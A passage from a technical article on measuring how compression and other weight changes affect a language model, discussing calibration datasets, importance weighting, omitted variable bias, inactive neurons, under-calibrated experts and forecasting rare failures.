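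In a separate experiment in the same paper, Thrash and colleagues repeated their pruning with two different sources of calibration text, FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) and RedPajama (a broad collection of pretraining text). These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30% of the residual stream removed.

| Calibration text | Method | KL on WikiText-2 (nats) | Mean accuracy, seven benchmarks (%) |
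|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | SliceGPT | 2.01 | 54.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | With average H | 1.43 | 55.7 |
| RedPajama | SliceGPT | 1.58 | 46.6 |
| RedPajama | With average H | 1.35 | 47.5 |

The new method beats SliceGPT with either text, but its advantage in KL divergence is 0.58 nats with FineWeb-Edu and only 0.23 with RedPajama. Switching the text changed accuracy by seven or eight points, while switching the method changed it by less than two. RedPajama produced the lower divergence on WikiText-2 but also the lower accuracy on the benchmarks, so which text is better depends on the test.

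Fitting the calibration set more closely didn't reliably help. When the researchers ran 10,000 more optimization steps for each choice of directions, the divergence on the calibration text fell slightly. But at 20% pruning, the divergence on WikiText-2 rose from 0.882 to 0.918 nats, although mean accuracy also rose by 0.6 points.

### One change, unequal harm

Different datasets give different answers partly because a single change to the weights harms some abilities much more than others. Monaco and colleagues stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at four bits using GPTQ and another common method, AWQ. The table shows accuracy in percent when the calibration data was sampled randomly.

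| Task | Original | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 78.1 | 70.1 | 36.1 |
| MMLU without mathematics (exam questions) | 62.3 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 74.4 | 71.8 | 74.7 |

AWQ more than halved the score on mathematics but hardly affected the score on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. An evaluator who used only BoolQ would prefer AWQ to GPTQ and consider both almost harmless.

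Pruning shows the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 80% of its size, its accuracy fell from 94% to 88% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but from 50% to under 2% on GSM8K.

Accuracy exaggerates some of these differences compared with KL divergence, because one wrong token can ruin a long answer. If compression gave each token a 1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of hundred-token mathematics solutions would contain no errors, compared with 99% of one-token answers. The average divergence per token could be the same in both cases, so divergence over complete answers is a better measure for someone who cares about complete answers.

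The choice of calibration data can determine which abilities a pruned model loses. Ding, Zhao and colleagues pruned a fifth of their model with SliceGPT, then retrained it on its original instruction data. The model solved 19.9% of the programming problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark when the calibration set was C4, and 69.6% when it was the instruction data, probably because C4 contains very little code. Average accuracy on the classification tasks was 66.3% and 66.6% respectively, so anyone checking only those tasks would have concluded that the choice of calibration set made no difference.

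Refusals raise a similar concern because ordinary web text and encyclopedia articles contain almost no examples of an assistant declining a harmful request, so weights that matter mainly for refusing can appear unimportant. Compression studies from 2025 and 2026 broadly warn that a compressed model can keep its scores on standard benchmarks while its safety behaviour gets worse, and some add safety prompts and refusals to the calibration data to prevent this. The amount of change in behaviour depends on the model and the method. Wang and colleagues did not test dialogue safety, and they advise against using their pruned models in safety-critical settings without further evaluation.

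### Repeating the estimate

A useful check needs two or three datasets that differ in ways likely to matter. WikiText and C4 are both mostly prose written for readers, so agreement between them is weak evidence about a chatbot. A better set might combine web text, realistic conversations that include some refusals, and code or mathematics. Each dataset should have enough independent texts to give a narrow interval. Text lengths should also be similar across datasets, or the comparison will mix the effects of content and length.

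To compare magnitudes across datasets, the evaluator should keep the model, the change and the measure of sensitivity fixed. If the change is pruning, the evaluator should prune the model once and measure the pruned model's KL divergence from the original on every dataset. Pruning again with each dataset would produce a different change each time, so the results would not estimate the same quantity.

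To check a ranking, the evaluator recomputes the scores on each dataset and counts how many of the parts marked for removal appear on every list. The right baseline is the overlap between two halves of a single dataset. If two halves of the web text share 95% of the marked parts, but the web text and the conversations share only 70%, sampling error can't explain most of the difference.

If the datasets rank the model's parts in the same order but give different magnitudes, any of them can guide what to prune, but none of them alone gives a trustworthy estimate of expected sensitivity. If the rankings differ, a cautious engineer can protect every part that scores as important on at least one dataset, though this means compressing the model less.

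In the running example, the first dataset gives an average of 0.029 nats. Suppose a second dataset contains 20% A, 62% B and 18% C. Its average is 0.141 nats, almost five times as high. Before choosing between the two figures, the evaluator should compare the datasets' averages within each kind of input. Here those averages are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the shares of A, B and C, and knowing the deployment shares would resolve it. If the averages within a kind differed by more than sampling error, that kind would be too broad.

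The range from 0.029 to 0.141 contains the deployment average of 0.085 because the deployment shares happen to be an equal mixture of the two datasets' shares. In general, if P is a mixture of the datasets, with weights a_k that add up to one, then

E_P[s(x)] = Σ a_k · E_Qk[s(x)],

which must lie between the lowest and highest of the datasets' averages. Without that condition, the range guarantees nothing. Two datasets with no C, one containing 80% A and 20% B and the other 60% A and 40% B, would give 0.018 and 0.026 nats. They agree fairly well, and both are less than a third of the true figure.

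## Reweighting the dataset to match deployment

An evaluator who can run the model on deployment inputs often doesn't need to reweight the dataset. The KL divergence, the true Fisher information and the Jacobian norm can be computed without correct answers, so the evaluator can compute s(x) on a random sample of deployment inputs and average the results. This average estimates E_P[s(x)] with only sampling error.

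Reweighting helps when measuring s(x) directly on deployment inputs is impossible or too expensive. A company may refuse to share conversations but be willing to say what percentage concern each topic. Measuring s(x) may require human graders, for example to judge whether rewording a medical question changed the substance of the answer. If they have already graded 1,000 examples from a dataset, grading 1,000 more from deployment may cost too much. In both cases, the evaluator keeps the existing values of s(x) and changes how much each one counts.

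### The weighted average

Multiplying and dividing each term of the target by Q(x) leaves it unchanged:

E_P[s(x)] = Σ P(x) · s(x) = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · s(x) = E_Q[w(x) · s(x)],

where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The step requires Q(x) > 0 for every input that occurs in deployment.

The standard source for using this identity under covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that the identity turns a weighted average error on training data into the average error on test data. Shimodaira found that, when fitting a statistical model with plenty of data, P/Q is the best weight if the model has the wrong form, and equal weights are best if it has the right one. The equal-we
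ights result doesn't usually carry over to an average of sensitivities, because that average usually depends on the mix of inputs, whereas a model of the right form recovers the same relationship from any mix.

On a dataset of n examples, the estimate is (1/n) Σ w_i s_i. Most people use the self-normalized form instead:

Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i.

Self-normalized importance sampling needs the weights only up to a constant factor. Its estimate has a small bias, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples, faster than the standard error (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018, *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*).

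In the running example, the weights recover the deployment average of 0.085 nats.

| Kind | Dataset share | Deployment share | Weight | Inputs per 1,000 | Part of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 800 | 0.005 |
| B | 18% | 40% | 2.22 | 180 | 0.020 |
| C | 2% | 10% | 5 | 20 | 0.060 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | **0.085** |

The dataset shares can be calculated from counts of the inputs in the dataset. If a sample of 1,000 happened to contain 25 C inputs instead of 20, each would get a weight of 4 instead of 5, and together they would still count for 10%. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification.

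### Estimating the weights with a classifier

When the inputs don't fall into a few countable kinds, a classifier can estimate the weights. The evaluator takes n inputs from the dataset and N from deployment, and trains a model to predict which of the two samples each input came from. Let c(x) be the predicted probability that x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal (N/n) · P(x)/Q(x), so

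w(x) = (n/N) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 inputs from each source, the running example has 100 C inputs from deployment and 20 from the dataset. A perfect classifier would therefore give a C input a probability of 100/120, or 0.833, of coming from deployment. The odds are 5, which is the correct weight for C. Training the classifier doesn't require values of s, so the deployment inputs don't need to be graded, and their owner could run the classifier privately and release only the weights.

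The probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1, where small errors change the weights a lot. If the classifier gave C a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.833, C's weight would be 9 and the self-normalized estimate would rise from 0.085 to 0.123. A classifier that separates the samples perfectly is also a problem, because it means the dataset contains nothing like the deployment inputs.

*Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that any classifier that outputs probabilities works, such as logistic regression. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that if the classifier is nearly as good as the best possible one, its odds work as importance weights after extreme values are truncated. Logistic regression has the right form when P and Q belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal and binomial distributions. That is not a reasonable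 assumption for raw text, so in practice people apply the classifier to a numerical summary of each input.

### What the weights cost in precision

Heavily weighted examples dominate a weighted average, which makes it less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal. In the running example with n = 1,000, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 1,701, so the effective sample size is 588. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that it is approximately n/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence used in the first section's bound.

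This suggests that the 1,000 weighted examples are as informative as 588 deployment inputs. But 588 deployment inputs would include about 59 of kind C, while the dataset has only 20, and those 20 supply 71% of the estimate.

The discrepancy comes from a shortcut in the formula. For large n, the variance of the self-normalized average is about

(1/n) · E_P[ w(x) · (s(x) − μ)² ], with μ = E_P[s(x)].

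If the weight were uncorrelated with the squared deviation, the variance of the reweighted estimate would be E_P[w(x)] · Var_P(s)/n. Since E_P[w(x)] is 1 + χ², dividing n by it gives the usual formula for effective sample size, which is 588 here. But the weight and squared deviation are strongly correlated, because C has both the largest weight and by far the largest deviation, so the formula leaves out 63% of the variance. With the full variance, the effective sample size is about 220, close to the 200 deployment inputs that would contain 20 of kind C. The 95% interval around 0.085 is ±0.023, compared with ±0.014 for 588 deployment inputs.

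Elvira and colleagues trace this shortcut to work by Kong in the early 1990s and estimate that thousands of publications use it. They object that the formula ignores the quantity being averaged, even though the same weighted examples can estimate one quantity very well and another very badly. The formula also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different check, which is that the largest weight should be a small fraction of the total, such as 1%. It is 0.5% in the running example, so the estimate passes, but this check also ignores s. For sensitivity, it is more informative to sort the examples by w_i·s_i and see how few of them account for most of the estimate.

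If the dataset has no C inputs, these diagnostics improve. The effective sample size rises to 688, and the largest weight falls to 0.24% of the total. But reweighting A and B to their deployment proportions gives 0.028, a third of the true figure. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the general problem that, when every example has a moderate weight, the sample variance can look acceptable even though the estimate is far too low.

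The average weight is a partial check on coverage, since E_Q[P(x)/Q(x)] is 1 when Q covers everything in P. Without C, the weights average 0.9, because a tenth of deployment has no counterpart in the dataset. The self-normalized form divides by this average, which hides the shortfall, so the average is worth checking first. But the shortfall shows up only if C was counted as a separate kind in deployment. If the company's summary put C under B, the weights would average 1 and the estimate would be 0.030.

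### Why not use the whole input

A classifier that reads every detail of an input could in principle give exact weights, but the number of examples needed grows very quickly. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under a condition that often holds for large systems, importance weighting needs roughly exp(KL) examples, where KL is the divergence of P from Q. For kinds A, B and C, this divergence is 0.245 nats, which is negligible here.

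Suppose inputs have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of the dataset and 70% of deployment. Each feature contributes only 0.08 nats, but together they contribute 8.2, and exp(8.2) is about 3,700. The theorem leaves a margin of roughly a factor of 50 either way. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated the same case as coin tosses, with up to a million draws. The standard error estimated from the data stayed fairly small throughout, so it was not a reliable sign of whether the estimate had converged.

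People therefore compute weights from a few summary features and often limit the largest weights as well. Both choices introduce errors of their own.

### Clipping large weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit B with B. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) describes how a lower limit reduces the variance but makes the estimate biased if any true weight exceeds B.

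In the running example, a limit of 2.5 halves C's weight and leaves the others unchanged. The standard error for 1,000 examples falls from 0.012 to 0.006, but the self-normalized estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.058, a bias of more than four times the new standard error. Clipping reduces the root-mean-square error, which combines both kinds of error, only when the dataset in this example has fewer than about 130 examples.

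A gentler option is to flatten the weights. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The first raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives the plain average and λ = 1 gives the fully weighted one. With λ = ½, the estimate in the running example is 0.049. The second replaces each weight P/Q with P/(λQ + (1 − λ)P), which never exceeds 1/(1 − λ).

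These methods come largely from work on training models, where a few huge weights can make the result depend on a handful of examples. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that the result can depend on just one example, and that the weights often lack the finite mean square that the usual guarantees require. When estimating expected sensitivity, clipping is riskier if the inputs with the largest weights are also the most sensitive, because it then leaves much of that sensitivity out of the estimate.

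Collecting more C inputs reduces the variance without adding bias. Suppose the evaluator uses post-stratification, and the standard deviation of s within each kind equals that kind's mean. With 20 C inputs, the 95% interval is ±0.026, and C accounts for 99% of the variance. Adding 180 C inputs would make the dataset 18% larger and narrow the interval to ±0.009. This follows the classical rule of sampling each input in proportion to P(x) times the size of the quantity being averaged. Under this rule, which Chatterjee and Diaconis credit to Kahn and Marshall, C would make up 71% of the dataset.

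### What summary features leave out

If the weights use the whole input, the covariate shift assumption holds exactly, because s(x) is fixed for each complete input. If the weights depend only on a summary t, such as the topic, reweighting can fail, because inputs with the same t may have a different average sensitivity in the dataset than in deployment.

For example, suppose half of the dataset's C inputs are long questions with a sensitivity of 0.10, and half are short ones with a sensitivity of 1.10. Their average is still 0.60. If 90% of the C inputs in deployment are short, C's average in deployment is 1.00 and the average across all deployment inputs is 0.125, but reweighting by kind still gives 0.085. The Warsaw chatbot could have this problem, since students' questions were less than half as long as the generated ones. Weighting by topic would make questions about class schedules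 count 3.3 times as much but would not change their length.

Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. To see how large it can be, let w(t) = P(t)/Q(t) be the weight based on the summary, and let g(t) be the dataset's average sensitivity among inputs with that summary. The true deployment average minus the reweighted one is

E_Q[ (w(x) − w(t)) · (s(x) − g(t)) ].

The omitted information therefore matters only if it predicts both how over-represented an input is in deployment and how sensitive the model is on it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, adapt a bound from causal inference to this setting:

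|bias| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Here σ is the root-mean-square error of g(t) as a prediction of s, and ν is the root mean square of the summary weights. The evaluator can estimate both. The other three quantities depend on the omitted information:

- C_Y² is the fraction of the remaining variance in s that the omitted information would explain.
- C_D² is the fraction by which it would increase the mean square of the weights.
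- ρ is the size of the correlation between the two factors in the formula for the bias.

In the example with long and short questions, σ is 0.071 and ν is 1.30, so their product is 0.092. Question length explains all the remaining variance, so C_Y and ρ are both 1. C_D is 0.43. The bound is 0.040, exactly the gap between 0.125 and 0.085. An evaluator who didn't know about question length would have to guess C_D. Lin and colleagues suggest dropping a known feature, measuring how strong an omitted variable it would have been, and using that strength to guide the guess.

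Some information is outside the text, such as who wrote it, and some is in the text but missing from its numerical summary. When a program computes s(x) from the full input, only the second kind can cause this bias. When people grade the outputs, information outside the text can also cause it, because different graders may judge the same answer differently.

The paper's main experiment tested whether GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, could predict its results on altered versions of those problems. One altered set changed only surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic needed to solve the problems. The standard adjustment for observable differences predicted better performance than GPT-4.1 achieved on both sets, and the error was larger on the set with changed logic.

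Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems during training. Such exposure would be hard to account for in any weights, because a question's wording doesn't reveal whether a model has trained on it. The earlier comparison of training and test photographs suggests that reweighting to estimate sensitivity has the same problem.

They also compared several ways of summarizing the text, from word lists to GPT-4.1 itself. On the problems with changed logic, GPT-4.1 left the least unexplained and showed a large difference from the originals. Most of the other summaries gave a ν² close to 1, which indicates almost no difference between the two sets. Since the effective sample size is about n/ν², a crude summary can make it look close to n because the summary doesn't capture what changed.

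As the assumed strength of the omitted variables increased, the bound eventually reached GPT-4.1's true performance. The bound can therefore allow for the missing information, but Lin and colleagues used the true answers to find the required strength, and an evaluator normally lacks those answers. The best value also varies by dataset. When Lin and colleagues used the bound to train models, the most helpful value of ρ·C_Y·C_D was about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Assuming much higher values made the models worse.

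### Adding a cheap predictor

A rough prediction of s(x) can reduce the dependence on the weights. Suppose people have graded the dataset, and a language model can grade any input cheaply but less reliably. Call its prediction g(x). Then

E_P[s(x)] = E_P[g(x)] + E_Q[ w(x) · (s(x) − g(x)) ].

The evaluator averages the predictions g(x) over deployment inputs, then uses the weighted graded dataset to correct their average error. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it needs only the weights or the predictor to be right. The correction removes the predictor's average error if the weights are right. If the predictor is right, s(x) − g(x) is zero on average for every x, so the weights don't matter.

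In the running example, suppose the predictor is correct for A and B but gives 0.40 for C instead of 0.60. The deployment average of its predictions is 0.065, and the correction adds 0.02 × 5 × 0.20 = 0.020, for a total of 0.085. If C's weight were wrongly set to 2.5, the total would be 0.075, compared with 0.055 from the plain weighted average without a predictor. If the dataset had no C, the total would be 0.065, which is much better than the plain weighted average of 0.028 but relies on unchecked predictions for C.

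Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use cheap signals differently. Their method, LACE, assumes that people have graded a random subset of a benchmark, while signals such as scores from a judge model are available for every question. It takes the deployment-weighted average of the human grades and subtracts

β × (weighted average signal in the graded subset − weighted average signal in the whole benchmark).

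For example, suppose the model gets 72% on the graded subset, where the judge's average score is 0.80, while the judge's average over the whole benchmark is 0.76. The subset was probably a little easier than the whole benchmark. If β is 0.5, the corrected score is 70%. If the judge always scores too high by the same amount, the corrected score doesn't change, because the excess appears in both averages and cancels. LACE estimates β from the data to minimize the variance.

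The theory assumes that the evaluator knows the deployment weights, that these weights have an upper limit, and that questions with the same profile, such as the same topic and difficulty, yield the same distribution of grades and signals on the benchmark and in deployment. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the literature assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly. LACE makes the estimate more precise, but it can't correct for wrong weights because it collects its signals on the benchmark and not on deployment inputs.

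LACE's deployment-weighted score has not yet been tested experimentally. The experiments measured how accuracy varied with features such as difficulty, on eight benchmarks of 500 questions each. With 50, 100 or 200 human grades, LACE's mean squared error was on average 5.5 times lower than that of the grades alone, while the best alternative's was 2.6 times lower. These errors were measured against the result on the same 500 questions. For the wider population of questions, the theory limits the gain to the number of questions divided by the number graded, or 2.5 when people have graded 200 of 500.

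*OTROPE*, by Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), uses human grades of an older model's responses to estimate how good a newer model's responses are. The prompts come from the same distribution, so P and Q differ only in the responses. Small language models grade the new responses, and OTROPE corrects the average of those grades using the small models' weighted errors on the old responses, as in the doubly robust formula.

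OTROPE gets its weights without estimating P/Q. An embedding model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. OTROPE then weights the old responses to minimize their Wasserstein distance from the new ones. Because the weights only have to be non-negative and add up to one, the exact solution gives each old response a weight equal to the share of new responses for which it is the nearest match. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the matching to make it faster to compute.

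They tested this on human preferences between pairs of responses, estimating how often the newer model would win. The table gives the average error in percentage points. The mixed target combines responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from people.

| Method | Mixed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights, no predictor | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Small judges with unweighted correction | 10.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
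| Small judges with classifier weights | 12.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| OTROPE | 7.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| One large judge (DeepSeek-V3.1), no correction | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 22.8 |

The first row seems to understate how well importance weighting can work. The formula that Xiang and colleagues give for it doesn't divide by the total weight, so the estimate falls towards zero when most of the weights are near zero. OTROPE's 2.2-point lead on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also uncertain, because OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across only ten runs.

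The evidence for combining weights with a predictor is stronger. On the mixed target with 1,600 graded examples, the error was 25.6 points with the small judges alone, 25.8 with the matching weights alone, and 7.1 with both. The choice of features also mattered. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embeddings with simple word counts, classifier weights slightly beat OTROPE in one of the four comparisons on Chatbot Arena data and tied with it in another.

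OTROPE's guarantee holds only if every region of the embedding space that contains new responses also contains old ones, and if the judges' error varies smoothly across that space. Even then, the guaranteed rate of improvement depends on the embeddings' effective number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the part of the error limit that comes from the graded examples would take about 1,000 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

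No published work tests either method on sensitivity, though s(x) could replace the human grade in both formulas. Smoothness would be the doubtful assumption for OTROPE, as it was for Sun and colleagues' bound. But OTROPE assumes that the predictor's error is smooth, not s itself, which is more plausible if the predictor already captures most of the jump in sensitivity between kinds of input. If the graded data contained no C inputs, OTROPE would still match each C input to its nearest neighbour, however far away, so an evaluator should check the distances between matched inputs as well as the final estimate.

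## Finding what the dataset cannot show

Reweighting can only change how much each value of s(x) in the dataset counts. Some properties of a model don't affect those values, so an evaluator has to look for them by examining the model's weights or constructing new inputs.

### Parameters the dataset never uses

In the smallest network that Scherlis and Belrose studied, a handwritten-digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, some weights appeared to have no effect because several pixels were blank in all 773 validation images. The weights for a blank pixel multiply zero, like θ on input 0 in the one-parameter model, but they would start to matter if someone wrote a digit off-centre.

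A linear model with two features shows how large the resulting error can be. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is always 1, and x₂ is always 0 in the dataset and always 3 in deployment. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to both weights, then

average squared change in the output = σ²(x₁² + x₂²).

The sensitivity is σ² on the dataset and 10σ² in deployment, and the usual diagnostics do not detect the difference. The measured sensitivity to w₂ is zero on every example, so its standard error is zero, every bootstrap resample gives zero, and importance weighting cannot change it. An engineer pruning by these scores would delete w₂ first. If w₂ were 2, deleting it would shift every deployment output by 6.

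Something similar happens in many older language models, whose neurons output zero unless their combined input is positive. When such a neuron is inactive, a small change to its incoming weights leaves it inactive, and its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero, so both sets of weights have zero measured sensitivity.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for inactive neurons in the OPT model family, using over 20 million tokens of text that included encyclopedia articles, computer code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. Inactive neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be unable to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data.

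Zero is the right sensitivity for every input if a neuron can never activate, but it is wrong for some inputs if the neuron responds to a rare pattern that they contain. The second case is plausible because the same model has 5,351 neurons that each respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them detects "weather", and its weights would look useless on a dataset that never mentions the weather.

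There is also evidence for the first explanation, at least in newer models. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a popular training algorithm called Muon can give some neurons persistently small updates, until those neurons contribute almost nothing to the output. It reports dead neurons in open-weight models trained with Muon, mostly in the early layers. Muon is newer than OPT, so it can't account for the neurons that Voita and colleagues found.

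Inactivity on a few examples is much weaker evidence. In a test of factual knowledge, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on an example stayed inactive across the whole test set.

### Experts that receive too few tokens

This problem is more common in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest current models. A router sends each token to only a few experts, so a calibration set may give some experts thousands of tokens and others almost none.

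The matrix C from the section on compression is the average of xxᵀ over a layer's calibration inputs. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that C is singular if an expert receives fewer tokens than it has input values, so some changes to the weights have a predicted error of exactly zero. For example, an expert with 4,096 input values that receives 1,000 tokens has at least 3,096 independent directions in which the predicted error is zero. Engineers typically add a small constant to the diagonal of C so that the calculation can run, but the constant contains no information about those directions.

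The neglected experts may also be more fragile. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) argues that experts specializing in less common tokens produce weaker activations, so the model's performance is more sensitive to rounding their weights.

More varied calibration text helps, though it may not solve the problem. *QuantaSpike* (2026) extended its quantization method to a mixture-of-experts model and had to skip 7,854 of 18,432 expert calibration entries for lack of data. A more diverse calibration set reduced this to 4,944, which is still 27%. The model's perplexity was 12.254 both times. Perhaps calibrating the extra entries made no difference, or perhaps the evaluation text rarely used those experts either. An evaluation set with the same gaps as the calibration set can't show which explanation is right.

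### Searching for inactivity

Unused parameters are easier to find than missing kinds of input, because finding them requires no knowledge of deployment. The evaluator runs the model on the dataset and counts how many examples activate each neuron or expert. In many newer models a neuron's output is rarely exactly zero, so the evaluator should count a neuron as active only when the magnitude of its output exceeds a small threshold. The evaluator should list neurons and experts with a count of zero as unmeasured, not insensitive.

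Counting does not detect parameters that are active but never tested separately. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in every example. Raising w₁ by δ and lowering w₂ by δ then leaves every output on the dataset unchanged. If deployment contains inputs with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the same change shifts the output by 2δ. The evaluator can detect this from the matrix C, which has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction (1, −1). For a large layer, the evaluator can look for eigenvalues that are zero or close to it.

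The next step is to look for inputs that use the unmeasured parts. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, describes calibrating with prompts from several domains and the original model's answers to them, which together activated nearly all the experts. If no such inputs turn up, it is safer to leave those parts uncompressed. *Efficient Quantization* chooses which experts to protect without calibration data. It keeps experts at higher precision when their router weights change less during fine-tuning, because smaller changes indicate experts that learn rarer tokens.

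### Equal outputs, unequal sensitivity

Even a dataset containing every possible input would not reveal a model's sensitivity to parameter changes if the evaluator could see only the model's outputs. For example, in a model with two weights in sequence, f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but adding a fixed amount to w₁ then changes the output ten times as much as before.

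The sensitivity does change. If w₁ changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by w₂xδ, so the squared sensitivity to w₁ is w₂²x². Similarly, the squared sensitivity to w₂ is w₁²x². The table gives the values for x = 1.

| Version | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Squared sensitivity to w₁ | Squared sensitivity to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rescaled | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

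Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both weights typically changes the original model's output by 0.014 and the rescaled model's by 0.10. In this example, the outputs set a lower limit on the sensitivity but no upper limit. The squared sensitivities to the two weights add up to (w₁² + w₂²)x². For a fixed product of the weights, this sum is smallest when the weights are equal in size, and it can be arbitrarily large.

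Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved a general version of this for networks whose neurons output zero unless their combined input is positive. Multiplying such a neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one layer can be scaled up and the next scaled down without changing the network's outputs. They were disputing the idea that networks generalize better when their training loss is "flat", meaning that it changes little when the weights do. They showed that rescaling can make the curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum where it isn't zero.

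Their theorem concerns the curvature of the loss, but the Fisher information changes in the same way. Dividing a weight by 10 in this kind of rescaling makes its gradient 10 times as large, so its diagonal entry in F becomes 100 times as large.

This argument shows that two models with identical outputs can differ greatly in sensitivity, but it doesn't show that trained models often do. It also depends on how the weights are changed. If the noise is 1% of each weight's size instead of a fixed amount, it typically changes the output by 0.014 in both versions of the example. Rounding falls between these two kinds of noise. If every weight in a layer has the same step size, set by the largest weight, rescaling the whole layer does no harm. But multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 10 could make the steps ten times as coarse for all the other weights in the layer.

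Engineers can make a model easier to compress by changing its weights in ways that preserve the function it computes. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* covers methods that rotate a model's internal values before rounding and fold the rotation into the neighbouring weights, so that the unrounded model's outputs stay the same. Sensitivity measured before such a transformation may therefore be wrong for the version users receive.

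The same limit applies to safety tests, since *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that testing only a model's outputs cannot guarantee how it will behave after a later update.

### Measuring with access to the weights

An evaluator who can change the weights can measure sensitivity directly on the copy of the model that will be deployed. If the developer won't release the weights, it can make the changes itself and share the resulting values of s(x). A customer who can see only the outputs can't measure sensitivity to rounding.

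It helps to perturb one layer at a time as well as the whole model. In the two-weight example, adding noise to both weights gives a total squared sensitivity of about 100 after rescaling. Testing each weight separately shows that nearly all of it comes from w₁.

Random noise can also miss a direction in which the model is unusually sensitive. A few random directions are enough to estimate a large model's average sensitivity (see the section on parameter changes), but they are unlikely to reveal a rare extreme. Suppose a model has a million parameters and a curvature of 1 in every direction except one, where it is 10,000. The average curvature is 1.01, and almost every random direction will give a value close to that. An update along the exceptional direction would do 10,000 times as much harm as an equally large update along an ordinary one.

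The evaluator should include realistic changes among the directions to test, such as the planned rounding, a trial round of pruning and a few short fine-tuning runs on different data. For small changes, the evaluator can also estimate and test the direction with the largest Fisher information. The evaluator should report each result separately, since an average would hide the most damaging direction.

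### Rare inputs with very large effects

Suppose one input in a million belongs to a further kind, D, on which a change to the model causes a divergence of 20 nats. Kind D adds only 0.00002 nats to the average divergence. A dataset of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no inputs of kind D, even if it comes from the same distribution as deployment. But a service that handles ten million inputs a day would receive about ten of kind D.

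For failures like this, the largest value of s(x) matters more than the average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for forecasting extreme values from a small evaluation set. It studies each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces an unwanted behaviour. This measure is informative even when the evaluation contains no failures, because a query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a one-in-a-million probability of doing so.

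The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ.
4. To forecast the highest score among n deployment queries, find the point on the line where S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

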